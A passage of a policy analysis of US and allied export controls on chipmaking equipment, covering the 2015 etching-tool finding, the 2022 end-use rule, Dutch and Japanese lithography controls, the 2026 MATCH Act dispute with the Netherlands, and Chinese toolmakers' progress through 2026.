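If so, China had caught up in complete etching tools before it did in their components. The finding of foreign availability was still correct under the law, since the supplier was Chinese and its product was on sale in China. But it was a weaker sign of Chinese independence than it seemed, because Washington might have been able to interrupt the supply of tools by cutting off their parts. BIS published nothing on whether it had considered this.

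### The case for lifting the control, and the case against

An export control can hurt the country that imposes it even if it denies the target nothing. A Chinese fab that could immediately buy a suitable tool from AMEC had less reason to wait for an American company to get a licence. A lost sale would have reduced the American company's research budget and given AMEC money and experience. Selling American tools freely might even have slowed AMEC's progress, because a young toolmaker improves by working with customers, and some of AMEC's might have bought American tools instead.

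These are good reasons to stop controlling 65-nanometre tools. They are less convincing for the best American machines, because BIS published no evidence that Chinese companies could match those. It may have seen better Chinese tools than it was willing to describe. On the published record, though, the finding supported lowering the size limit more clearly than removing it.

The assessment also left out commercial demand. In 2015 US officials were applying a law about military potential, which did not require them to consider how many AI processors Chinese companies might want. By 2022 this demand was one of their main concerns.

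Washington also lost leverage and information when it removed the entry. The entry had covered components specially designed for the tools, so the United States gave up a control on parts as well as on complete machines. Licences had let officials learn where machines were going. They had also let officials attach conditions, which BIS cannot do when a sale needs no licence. When a commenter later warned that Chinese foundries might resell American equipment to military manufacturers, BIS's October 2023 rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, cited licence conditions among the safeguards.

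The decision was also hard to reverse through Wassenaar, where one member can block a new control. The United States acted alone when it restricted etching tools again.

### The end-use rule of October 2022

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) did not restore the old entry but required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction that the exporter knew was for producing chips at a Chinese fab that made advanced ones. Advanced chips were roughly processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, working memory at 18 nanometres or less, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. Exporters also needed a licence if they did not know whether a fab made such chips. No licence exception applied, and BIS would presume denial unless the fab's owner was based in the United States or certain friendly countries.

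An American company could therefore sell an etching tool to a Chinese fab making 28-nanometre chips, but would probably be refused permission to sell the same tool to one making 14-nanometre chips. Controlling sales by what the fab makes suited machines that work at many process nodes, since a control based on their technical characteristics would either fail to cover some advanced fabs or restrict many ordinary ones.

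The 2022 rule is consistent with the 2015 finding, which concerned whether China's military could get enough tools of a certain standard without American suppliers. The rule aimed to stop Chinese fabs from making advanced chips, which requires tools for many different etching steps, all reliable enough to give a decent yield. AMEC could have met the 2015 standard and still been unable to equip a whole advanced fab.

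The principle behind the finding carried less weight in later controls. BIS cited "regional stability" when it imposed the 2022 controls on chipmaking machines, so the foreign availability test, which applies only to national security controls, did not cover them. A year later BIS moved the listed machines under national security controls, but the end-use rule also covers unlisted items, and exporters have no obvious way to use the test to challenge that rule. When a commenter objected that some of the restricted equipment was already widely available in China, BIS answered only that it gave priority to coordinating controls with other governments.

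BIS brought part of the principle back in October 2023. In its replies to comments, it said it would presume approval for an item if a foreign-made product outside US jurisdiction performed the same function. Exporters did not have to show that the substitute existed in any particular quantity. The new policy was stricter than the old test on American content, because a foreign tool with enough American parts or technology to fall under US jurisdiction would not count as a substitute.

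BIS reversed its policy on parts more directly. In 2013 it had made it easier for AMEC to buy American components, but the October 2022 rule also required licences for American goods used to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China, including the kind of components AMEC had been approved to receive. At first the rule covered even uncontrolled items such as screws and tubing, but a year later BIS narrowed it to items on the control list. The agency was trying to prevent Chinese toolmakers from catching up, explaining that letting China continue to develop its own tools "would erode the effectiveness" of the restrictions on advanced fabs.

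The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), which represents American chipmakers, warned that the rule would become "both ineffective and counterproductive" unless allies with similar capabilities soon adopted comparable controls. If the allies refused, it wanted BIS to license civilian sales wherever foreign suppliers offered enough equivalent products. The foreign direct product rules of October 2022 did not generally cover chipmaking machines, so Japanese and European companies could still sell Chinese fabs many of the tools that American companies could not.

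## Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, 2019 to 2026

The United States needed help from the Netherlands and Japan to close the gap left by its October 2022 rules. It needed the Dutch most, because no American company makes the lithography machines that print advanced chips. Because an ally holds the decisive lead in lithography, the case bears directly on the argument's third premise, that allies join controls partly because their industries depend on the leader's technology.

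### ASML and its American parts

An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, turning each droplet into a plasma that gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. That is about a fourteenth of the wavelength used in the best DUV machines. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Engineers took about two decades to make the technology reliable enough for continuous factory use. ASML's Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up on EUV and kept making DUV machines. A newcomer would also have to find substitutes for ASML's suppliers, including the German companies Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, which makes the lasers.

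Much of the early research on EUV was American. The US Energy Department's national laboratories worked on it in the 1990s, and from 1997 a group of chipmakers led by Intel paid them to continue. The US government let ASML join the project in 1999, in return for promises to do research and buy components in America. ASML bought its last competitive American rival in 2001. In 2013 it bought Cymer, the San Diego company that makes light sources for its EUV and DUV machines.

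ASML therefore depends on a factory in California, and the machines it assembles in the Netherlands contain American parts and chips made with American tools. Under the de minimis and foreign direct product rules, this American content gives the United States legal authority over the machines. The United States has less practical leverage over the DUV machines that ASML still sells to China, because a Japanese company, Gigaphoton, also makes DUV light sources. Only ASML makes an EUV source good enough for mass production.

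The United States also depends on ASML. Intel designed its next manufacturing process around ASML's newest EUV machines, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* in the opinion newsletter amuse on X. Cutting ASML off from American parts altogether would also hurt Intel, so Washington can more plausibly restrict the use of those parts in machines bound for China.

### The EUV machine that China never received

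In 2018 SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML, and the Dutch government licensed the export. American officials wanted to stop the sale but had no legal means, because the machine contained too little American content to exceed the de minimis threshold for US export controls. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, according to amuse on X. The Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed in 2019. ASML never shipped the machine and has not delivered an EUV machine to China since.

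The Dutch did what Washington wanted even though it had no jurisdiction over the sale, which suggests that they found the security argument persuasive. They may also have expected the Americans to lower the content threshold if they refused, as BIS later did for other machines. In any case, the Dutch gave up only a new kind of trade with China, while ASML's existing sales of DUV machines continued.

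### Rules in Washington, Tokyo and The Hague, 2022 to 2024

The October 2022 rules affected ASML immediately by requiring American citizens and residents, wherever they worked, to get a licence before helping Chinese fabs make advanced chips. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, but its Dutch engineers could continue.

In January 2023 American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington but did not publish its terms. Japan then required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment from 23 July. The Dutch rules took effect on 1 September and covered some deposition tools and the more advanced immersion lithography machines. An immersion machine is a DUV machine that holds a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets it print finer lines. Neither government named China in its rules.

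The Dutch rule applied to immersion machines that could align successive patterns to within 1.5 nanometres. This accuracy matters for multi-patterning because the lines of each pass must fit between those of the last. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over immersion machines accurate to within 2.4 nanometres if they contained any controlled American content and were going to fabs that made advanced processors. Two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and the NXT:1980i, fell between the two limits.

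In September 2024 the Dutch government put such machines on its own control list, which under BIS's rules ended the American claim to control them. ASML told shareholders that it would apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for licences for the two models. The machines remained under control, but the Dutch government could again judge each sale. The Netherlands and Japan also won exemptions from BIS's December 2024 rule on foreign-made chipmaking tools, but South Korea did not.

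From 2022 to 2024, the United States claimed jurisdiction, an allied government then adopted its own rule, and that rule ended the American claim. This is fair evidence that Washington had influence because allied firms depended on American inputs. It does not show how much the Dutch would have done anyway, because they had already restricted their best immersion machines.

Chinese buyers also used the delays between these controls to buy more machines. The first Dutch controls on immersion machines came eleven months after the American rules, and the Dutch took another year to cover the older models. China accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. By one estimate in the same article, Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the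 end of 2023.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, to close the remaining gaps. Senator Ricketts's office said in *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) that the bill was meant to stop adversaries from buying chokepoint tools that they "cannot build themselves", whether from the United States or its partners.

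Under the bill, officials would first list the equipment and the Chinese fabs to restrict. American diplomats would then ask each allied supplier country to match two kinds of American control. One is an effective ban on selling the listed machines anywhere in China, except to existing foreign-owned fabs. The other restricts sales of almost any tool or part to the listed fabs, and servicing of machines already there. The deadlines differ between the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and the text before the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

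| Provision | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Officials list equipment and fabs | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| Allies must have matching controls | Within 150 days | Within 240 days |
| One possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Servicing at listed fabs | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

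If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, allies would have until 31 May under the Senate version, or 29 August with the extension. Under the House version they would have until 29 August, or 28 October with the extension. In both versions, officials could grant the extension only if an ally was already taking concrete, verifiable steps towards matching controls. Officials would also have to report what they had done to keep Chinese buyers from stockpiling in the meantime.

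The House text is less lenient on servicing than the table suggests, because one of its reporting clauses implies that officials would judge servicing licences by the same strict standard as sales licences.

If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself. It could claim jurisdiction over the foreign machine, since both texts cover goods with any American content and goods containing chips presumed to be made with American tools. It could also restrict components, for example by letting an American supplier ship a part to ASML only if the finished machine did not go to a listed Chinese fab. Commerce could lift these controls for a country that later adopted equivalent ones, and would have to restore them if that country weakened its rules.

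Existing rules work partly in this way but give officials more choice. In 2024 the Dutch could escape the American claim by putting two models on their own list and deciding each application as they saw fit. Under the MATCH Act they would also have to refuse nearly all the applications. An ally's own rules would need to have the same practical effect as the American ones.

The Senate bill also includes a test for when China has caught up. Chinese firms must be able to meet 75% of current demand from all the countries of concern, and a chipmaker outside those countries must be at least as willing to choose the Chinese tool as the market leader's. If Chinese fabs wanted 100 machines of some type a year and were the only buyers in those countries, Chinese toolmakers would have to be able to supply 75 of them, at a quality that a company like TSMC would accept. This is far stricter than the military-needs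 test officials applied to etching tools in 2015, and it comes much closer to measuring the production gap.

For lithography, however, the test would have no effect. The Senate bill puts all immersion machines on the list by name. Listed equipment would stay controlled until Congress changed the law, even if a Chinese company matched ASML. The House text also has a minimum list, but it would expire after five years.

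American toolmakers have an interest in the bill because they have lost Chinese orders that allied competitors could still accept. The House text would forbid officials to grant an extension that harmed the technological leadership of American companies relative to allied ones. Under another provision, nothing in the act directs the government to impose controls that allies do not match. Congress would avoid the problem of the 1980s, when the United States enforced stricter rules than its partners and lost sales to them. European critics can point to such clauses as evidence that Congress is partly protecting American business.

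### The bill's progress to 4 December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 36 votes to 8 in April. Three months later, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, carried a report that Senate managers would add it to the annual defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so a measure attached to one is very likely to become law.

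In early December Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, agreed to include all three bills in the defence bill, Eastland reported for Bloomberg. House and Senate leaders had already approved their inclusion, and his was the last consent they needed. By 4 December Congress had not published the final text, and both chambers still had to pass the bill. Sources disagree on its deadline for allies. *ASML Aktie* (2026), an analysis on a German investor site, gives 150 days, while the Hindustan Times article gives eight months, as does the House text.

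Eastland described one late concession, under which toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban. Its value depends on how often officials grant permission.

Some opponents of the bill favour pressure on allies. amuse on X argues that a president should be free to accept a package that Congress did not foresee. For example, the Dutch might offer to immediately stop servicing the most capable machines at a few Chinese plants if Washington let them keep supplying older factories case by case. A law that recognised only equivalent controls would give them no reason to make such an offer. The argument for the bill is that allies have little reason to meet a demand they expect a president to trade away, and that a deadline in law makes the American threat easier to believe.

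The model by Clayton and colleagues gives another reason for caution about the MATCH Act, which would commit Washington to a large demand. In the model, a dominant state keeps its influence longer by demanding little.

### Servicing the 340 machines

A ban on new sales would leave China with the machines it already has. China had imported 343 DUV machines from ASML by early 2026, according to VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung "đòn chí mạng*. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that China's largest memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A ban on sales alone would therefore hardly affect those companies before about 2029.

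The machines need constant maintenance, however. Multi-patterning wears them out faster, and small alignment errors accumulate from one pass to the next. ASML's engineers recalibrate the machines, replace parts and update the software, and IO+ says that without this work yields at Chinese fabs would fall within 12 to 18 months.

If a fab has 100 machines and a stock of new ones for three years of growth, a ban on sales changes nothing during those three years. If servicing also stops and 15% of the remaining original machines drop out of use each year, only 61 still work after three years, and the fab has to use its new machines as replacements. The 15% is invented, and nobody outside the fabs can know the true figure. Some Chinese engineers have worked beside ASML's staff for years and could do part of the maintenance themselves.

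China could also learn a lot about lithography machines if servicing were banned. In the Hindustan Times article, a lithography veteran writing under the pseudonym Lithos Graphein predicts that ASML's abandoned machines would probably pass to a Chinese company trying to build its own. That company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, has also argued that the bill would speed up Chinese competitors, though his company stands to lose business from it.

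The bill's supporters could accept some of this and still want the ban. A Chinese company that takes apart a 2018 machine learns how to build that machine, and it would also need suppliers for the lenses and light sources. The fabs that make China's AI chips would have trouble with their equipment during the years the bill's sponsors care about most.

### What China is worth to ASML

Published figures for China's share of ASML's sales in 2025 disagree. Zhang gives 29.1% of total net sales in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026), while IO+ gives 33%. The higher figure probably refers to sales of machines alone, which ASML reports separately from its income for servicing. On that reading, the figures are:

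| Year | China's share of machine sales | China's share of all sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 15% | |
| 2024 | About 40% | |
| 2025 | 33% | 29.1% |
| 2026 | | About 20% (ASML's forecast) |

China's share of ASML's sales fell in 2026 mainly because other customers bought much more. In 2025, China brought in about €9.5 billion of the company's €32.7 billion in sales. ASML expects total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, and China's fifth of that would be about €8.9 billion, only slightly less than the year before.

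ASML could replace some of the lost Chinese orders. Its managers expect that planned output in 2027 and 2028 will not fully meet demand, according to *ASML Aktie*, and some chipmakers already want to order for 2029 and 2030. ASML could therefore sell a machine that a Chinese fab is barred from buying to another customer, if that customer wants the same type. It could not replace lost servicing income this way, because that income comes from machines already installed in China. Servicing and upgrades made up about 28% of ASML's worldwide sales in the third quarter of 2026.

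JPMorgan's analysts estimate that the bill could cut ASML's 2028 sales by about 10%. IO+ reports that Dassen estimates a larger loss, 14% to 15% of revenue, from a full servicing ban. His figure probably includes lost sales of new machines to Chinese fabs, because servicing in China could hardly be worth that much on its own. It would have to account for half of ASML's service income worldwide.

### European and Japanese reactions

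The Dutch government lobbied quietly at first. By late June, ministers had made two trips to Washington, and NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as mainly irritated. European governments had assumed for months that President Trump, who prefers to bargain over chip restrictions, would keep the bill from passing.

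Dutch ministers changed their approach in November. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that the government wanted to make sure the MATCH Act did not pass. The next day the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all, as Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. Dutch members of parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that Washington was putting at risk the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

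The Dutch government says it shares the aim of preventing the misuse of dangerous technology, but it prefers to judge exports case by case. It does not accept that another country may decide what a Dutch company sells from the Netherlands. On 4 December Sjoerdsma also rejected the compromise on servicing licences. He said the government would consider how to resist enforcement if the bill passed, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*.

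The European Commission has supported the Dutch. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed". He privately urged trade ministers to keep their criticism quiet to avoid provoking Washington, according to a Politico report relayed by *Ευρώπη* (2026) in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. European officials who took their objections to the White House heard that the bill was Congress's idea and that the administration had not wanted it. The EU's own position is complicated because Brussels runs trade policy while each member state licenses its own exports. The Dutch government has spent years trying to get the other members to adopt controls like its own.

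President Macron of France said that Europe must show solidarity when a member comes under economic pressure. His trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, added that all the Union's instruments remained available, although Paris would not act impulsively. One such instrument is a 1996 regulation that lets the Union forbid European companies from obeying particular foreign laws. *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, includes both men's remarks, which it took from Western news agencies.

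The new rules could also cover Zeiss and Trumpf, German companies that supply ASML, according to UA.News' *Premier Holandii krytykuje amerykański MATCH Act*. Bernd Lange, a German member of the European Parliament, is among the critics who warn that Washington could lose Europe's trust if it enforces the rules selectively.

Japan has said much less in public. Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron would all face limits on their Chinese sales, and the government and the companies are worried. Their contacts in Congress have led them to expect that the sponsors may compromise on some of the broader provisions, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

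### Why the Dutch agreed in 2023 and refused in 2026

Nothing suggests that the Dutch became less dependent on American technology between 2023 and 2026. ASML still makes its light sources in California, and American law reached further into its products in 2026 than in 2019. Cooperation broke down even so, which is evidence that it did not depend mainly on the American technological lead. Dutch dependence does help to explain how the Dutch have resisted. They tried to stop the bill in Congress and then spoke of resisting its enforcement, which suggests that they expect ASML to have trouble ignoring it.

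A shared view of the threat explains the earlier cooperation better. EUV machines and the best immersion machines matter most for advanced military and AI chips, and the Dutch restricted both. The MATCH Act would cover many more machines. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, mostly for cars and consumer electronics, and could not expand that production without new DUV machines. The Dutch can fear China's military and still see no reason to limit China's supply of car chips. In 2020, Chorzempa expected this division.

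The threat does not fully explain the Dutch position. Chinese fabs also use the older immersion machines to make AI processors, and the bill's servicing rules apply to the companies that do so. If the Dutch shared the American view of those companies, they could have offered to stop servicing their machines while opposing the rest of the bill, but they have not publicly made such an offer.

Commercial cost explains Dutch policy better if it is judged by the business each measure would take from ASML, rather than by China's share of sales at the time. The Dutch tightened their controls in 2023 and 2024, when China was taking a record share of ASML's machines, but those controls left ASML free to sell China most of its DUV machines, and sales rose. They resisted most strongly in 2026, when China's share had fallen by half and other buyers were queuing. The MATCH Act would cut off nearly all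 new immersion machines and make the servicing income depend on Washington's decisions.

Japan has protested less loudly than the Netherlands, even though Tokyo Electron earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does. Japan lies next to China and relies on American forces for its defence, so a quarrel with Washington is more dangerous for it than for the Netherlands. Japan may also prefer to negotiate in private, or may have received better assurances from the sponsors.

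The Dutch also resent that Washington lets China buy goods they consider more dangerous. Sjoerdsma complained that the United States still allowed very advanced AI chips to go there while trying to restrict its allies further, according to another article from the German investor site *ASML Aktie* (2026). The US government had opened sales of Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review in January 2026, three months before the bill. The complaint also weakens the American case on its merits, because the Dutch may ask why a ten-year-old design of lithography machine is not safe to license if an H200 is.

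Congress has partly answered that complaint. The same defence package would bar sales to China of chips a generation better than the H200 for at least 18 months. Scott's approval made the package likely to pass, but the Dutch position did not soften, and Sjoerdsma rejected the servicing compromise a day or so later. If resentment or lost income had been his main objection, he would probably have welcomed at least some of these changes, though a minister who still hopes to defeat a bill has good tactical reasons to refuse any compromise.

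The arrangement the Dutch accepted in 2024 let them choose which sales to approve, while the one they refused in 2026 would make that choice for them. This was the biggest difference between the two, and the Dutch would still object to it even if Washington shared their view of China, paid for ASML's losses and stopped selling AI chips to Beijing.

The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, about when Congress expects to vote. If the bill becomes law and the allies do not match it, European governments will have to decide whether to tell their companies to ignore Washington, as they did over the Siberian pipeline in 1982. Ignoring Washington would be harder for ASML than it was for the companies then, because ASML would risk losing the American parts it needs for every EUV machine it sells to Taiwan, South Korea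 and the United States.

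## Chinese makers of chipmaking tools since 2022

Chinese toolmakers' share of China's chip equipment market rose from 8% in 2021 to 23.2% in 2025, according to *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* by Yole Group, a French market research firm. Yole expects the share to reach 39% by 2030. The share varies widely between production steps, which matters because a fab that lacks one kind of machine cannot make chips. The sponsors of the MATCH Act want to withhold machines that they say China cannot build.

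### What the headline percentages count

The China Semiconductor Industry Association gives a higher figure than Yole. It puts the Chinese-made share of equipment in the country's fabs at 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025 (van Gerven, 2026, *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*). Most of the difference comes from what each figure counts. The Chinese research firm Ijiwei measured the 2025 share both ways, and found that Chinese tools accounted for about 23% of chipmakers' spending on new equipment in China and 35% of the tools installed in their fabs (이, 2026, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, in the South Korean newspaper ETNews).

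Both figures can be right if Chinese tools are cheaper. If 35 of every 100 tools that chipmakers install are Chinese, and the average Chinese tool costs 55% as much as the average foreign one, Chinese tools account for 23% of spending. That price gap is plausible because the most expensive machines, for lithography, come from ASML.

The ETNews article describes the 35% as a share of all the tools in Chinese fabs, old and new, which is hard to believe. If the fabs had 100 tools at the end of 2024, 25 of them Chinese, and added 20 in 2025, then 17 of the 20 new tools would have to be Chinese for the share to reach 35% (42 of 120). The association more probably counts tools that fabs installed during the year. The wording of *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) fits this reading.

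Estimates based on spending also differ. For 2023, CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* puts the Chinese share at 9.6% and cites an estimate of 15% from Bernstein, an investment research firm. A change of a few points from one year to the next may therefore mean little, but the rise since 2021 is about three times the gap between these two estimates.

Some of the rise reflects official pressure. Beijing requires chipmakers that add capacity to buy more than half of their new equipment from Chinese suppliers, and it wants 70% for older process nodes by 2027, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Ramps Up Chip Tool Push, Sets 70% Target by 2027* (2026). A fab that would prefer a foreign tool may buy a Chinese one to get its expansion approved, so the shares probably overstate how good the tools are.

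Foreign companies can sell more chipmaking equipment in China even as their share of the market falls. Hwang and Milano, analysts at Bernstein, expect spending on this equipment in China to rise from $58 billion in 2026 to $77 billion in 2028. If the foreign share fell from 75% to 65%, foreign companies would still sell about $6.5 billion more in 2028 than in 2026.

### Etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection

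CSET measures Chinese toolmakers' share of worldwide sales, using revenue that companies report to the research firm TechInsights. Its latest figures, in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), are lower than estimates of their share within China but mostly consistent with them. CSIS estimates that Chinese toolmakers had 3.2% of world sales in 2023 and 9.6% of sales in China, as expected if they sold almost entirely at home and China bought a third of the world's equipment. On the same assumptions, CSET's 2025 figure of 10.2% for etching and cleaning implies a share of about 31% within China, which is consistent with Yole Group's estimate of over 30%.

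| Step | World sales, 2025 (CSET) | Sales in China, 2025 (Yole) | Tools in Chinese fabs, 2025 (industry association) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | 12.6% | Over 30% | |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% | Over 30% | Over 40% (etching) |
| Deposition | 9.8% | Over 30% | Over 40% |
| Inspection and measurement | | About 12% | 25% |
| Lithography | 0.2% | | 18% |

The lithography figures conflict. Tripling 0.2% gives less than 1%, far below the association's 18%, and price differences alone could hardly explain the gap. The association probably includes the simpler lithography machines used for packaging. CSET counts those separately, and Yole notes that Chinese lithography companies concentrate on them. For making the chips themselves at older nodes, *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking*, from Tom's Hardware, gives a Chinese share below 5%.

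Chinese companies have done much better in etching. An earlier CSET study found that their share of world sales of dry etching tools, which include the plasma tools that advanced chips need, rose from about 2% in 2019 to 11% in 2024. AMEC, which probably supplied the evidence for BIS's 2015 finding on etching tools, and Naura, a state-backed toolmaker, each had about 5%. American companies still had 59%. Chinese-owned firms also had 35% of the small market for tools that strip away used photoresist, level with Japan, but most of that share came from Mattson Technology, an American company that the investor Beijing E-Town bought in 2016.

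Chinese companies' share of world sales of deposition tools grew from 2% in 2019 to 7% in 2024 and 9.8% in 2025. In physical vapour deposition, Naura's share rose from 1% to 10%. But Chinese companies had less than 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time and is needed for the most advanced chips. A fab could therefore replace all its foreign deposition tools with Chinese ones only if it made older chips.

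ACM Research, a cleaning specialist listed in the United States but operating mostly in Shanghai, sold $901 million of equipment in 2025, 15% more than the year before. Progress has been slower in inspection and measurement, where the industry association's figure has risen by only about six points since 2022. KLA, the American leader, earned $4.01 billion from China in its 2025 fiscal year, a third of its revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*. This weakness affects every other step, because engineers need inspection tools to find out why a new etching or deposition machine is ruining chips.

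### From a working tool to a production line

Naura rose from the world's eighth-largest toolmaker in 2022 to the fifth-largest in 2025, when AMEC was thirteenth, according to a ranking by the Japanese firm Global Net in ECNS's *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (2026). The ranking rests partly on estimates, and some of Naura's revenue comes from equipment for batteries and solar panels. The ranking also does not show which chips the tools make. In February 2026 SMIC was still verifying AMEC's 14-nanometre etching equipment, according to TrendForce. AMEC also says that its technology serves TSMC's production lines down to 3 nanometres, although TSMC has not publicly confirmed how much it uses. Both could be true, because an advanced chip needs many different etching steps and a tool can be good enough for some but not others.

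A new etching or deposition tool on an advanced line usually takes 18 to 24 months after installation to be approved for production, while engineers check whether it sheds particles, drifts out of adjustment or breaks down. If a new tool spoils 2% of wafers on each pass, and each wafer passes through it ten times, the fab loses about 18% of its wafers to that tool. A production manager therefore has good reason to prefer a proven foreign model, even at twice the price.

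In May 2026 Richard Chang, the founder of SMIC, and Gerald Yin, the head of AMEC, appeared together on Chinese state television and asked fabs to give domestic tools more trial time. Chang suggested starting with batches of up to 100 wafers. Yin complained that Chinese customers still chose foreign tools out of habit, according to Tom's Hardware. The fabs were evidently still reluctant after more than three years of strict American controls. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* identifies the lack of close feedback between toolmakers and fabs as the critical barrier to good yields at advanced nodes.

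Chinese toolmakers are also competing hard with one another. Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* reports that dozens of firms are developing similar products for every step of production. AMEC's gross margin fell by 1.9 percentage points to 39.2% in 2025, and ACM Research's fell from 50.1% to 44.4%. Hsiao's *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (2026) reports that nine of ten listed companies increased their revenue by 13.9% to 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but most did not improve their margins. Low prices encourage fabs to try Chinese tools but leave each toolmaker with less money to develop better ones.

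### The first Chinese immersion machines

In July 2026 a state-owned company in Shanghai began producing immersion DUV machines in series, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Information. The company planned to make five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory-chip maker CXMT. The reporting did not name the company but said the developers included Shanghai Yuliangsheng, a state-backed start-up whose immersion machine SMIC had been testing since September 2025. Tom's Hardware links Yuliangsheng to SiCarrier, a toolmaker backed by Huawei, and compares its machine to one ASML introduced in 2008.

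By that comparison the design is about 17 years behind. It would still be useful to SMIC if it worked reliably and China could make enough of the machines, because an immersion machine can print 28-nanometre features in a single exposure and 7-nanometre features by multi-patterning.

Quantity is a bigger problem. ASML planned to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, to roughly 169 a year. If both companies keep to their plans, Chinese output will rise from 4% of ASML's to 12%, but ASML's annual lead will widen from 125 machines to about 149. By the end of 2027 China would have 25 domestic machines, compared with the 343 DUV machines it had imported from ASML by early 2026. The Chinese machines are also slower and less well built than ASML's, and each will probably spend months in qualification before it makes chips for sale.

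China's immersion lithography machines still use some critical components from Japan, and late deliveries by Chinese suppliers held back production in 2026. That June, the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, predicted that Chinese immersion lithography would reach commercial use in the mid-2030s. Series production began a month later, so the forecast looks too late for 28-nanometre chips, but it could still prove right for a machine that competes with ASML's on output and reliability.

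China has closed more of the production gap in the oldest types of lithography. In November 2026, the lithography company Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) said that its machines had processed more than 10 million wafers for leading Chinese chipmakers, according to Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*. These are dry machines, which use longer wavelengths than immersion machines and lack their film of water. Chinese chipmakers can use them for older chips and for the less demanding layers of newer ones.

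### EUV prototypes

In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had assembled a prototype EUV machine, partly from components of older ASML systems. According to TrendForce's summary of the Reuters report, the government wanted the machine to produce working chips by 2028, but 2030 seemed more realistic. In the autumn of 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up founded by alumni of a Tsinghua University laboratory, showed an EUV light source at a trade fair in Shanghai. The company says that the source has an output of 15 watts and that 90% of its components are Chinese. It expects to need three to five years to commercialise the technology.

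Each exposure of a wafer takes a certain amount of light, so a source with a seventeenth of the power has to light the wafer for about 17 times as long. This table compares Langdao's source with earlier ones, using figures from Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*.

| Source | Year | Power | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymer, in early ASML machines | 2012 | Up to 11 watts | While exposing wafers |
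| Cymer | 2013 | About 40 watts | Over extended periods |
| Gigaphoton, Japan | 2014 | 118 watts | Ten-minute test |
| ASML production machines | 2018–19 | 250 watts | Commercial production |
| Langdao Silex | 2026 | Over 15 watts | Prototype, not lit at the fair |

The 15 watts Langdao reports probably overstates the usable output of its light source. ASML measures power after a mirror has gathered the light, at the point where it enters the rest of the machine. Langdao has not said where it measures. Its laser delivers 1,000 watts, and slightly more than 2% of that becomes EUV light, which makes a little over 20 watts at the plasma. A figure of 15 watts allows for little loss of light on the way into the machine, so Langdao probably measured close to the plasma. The usable output would then be well below 15 watts.

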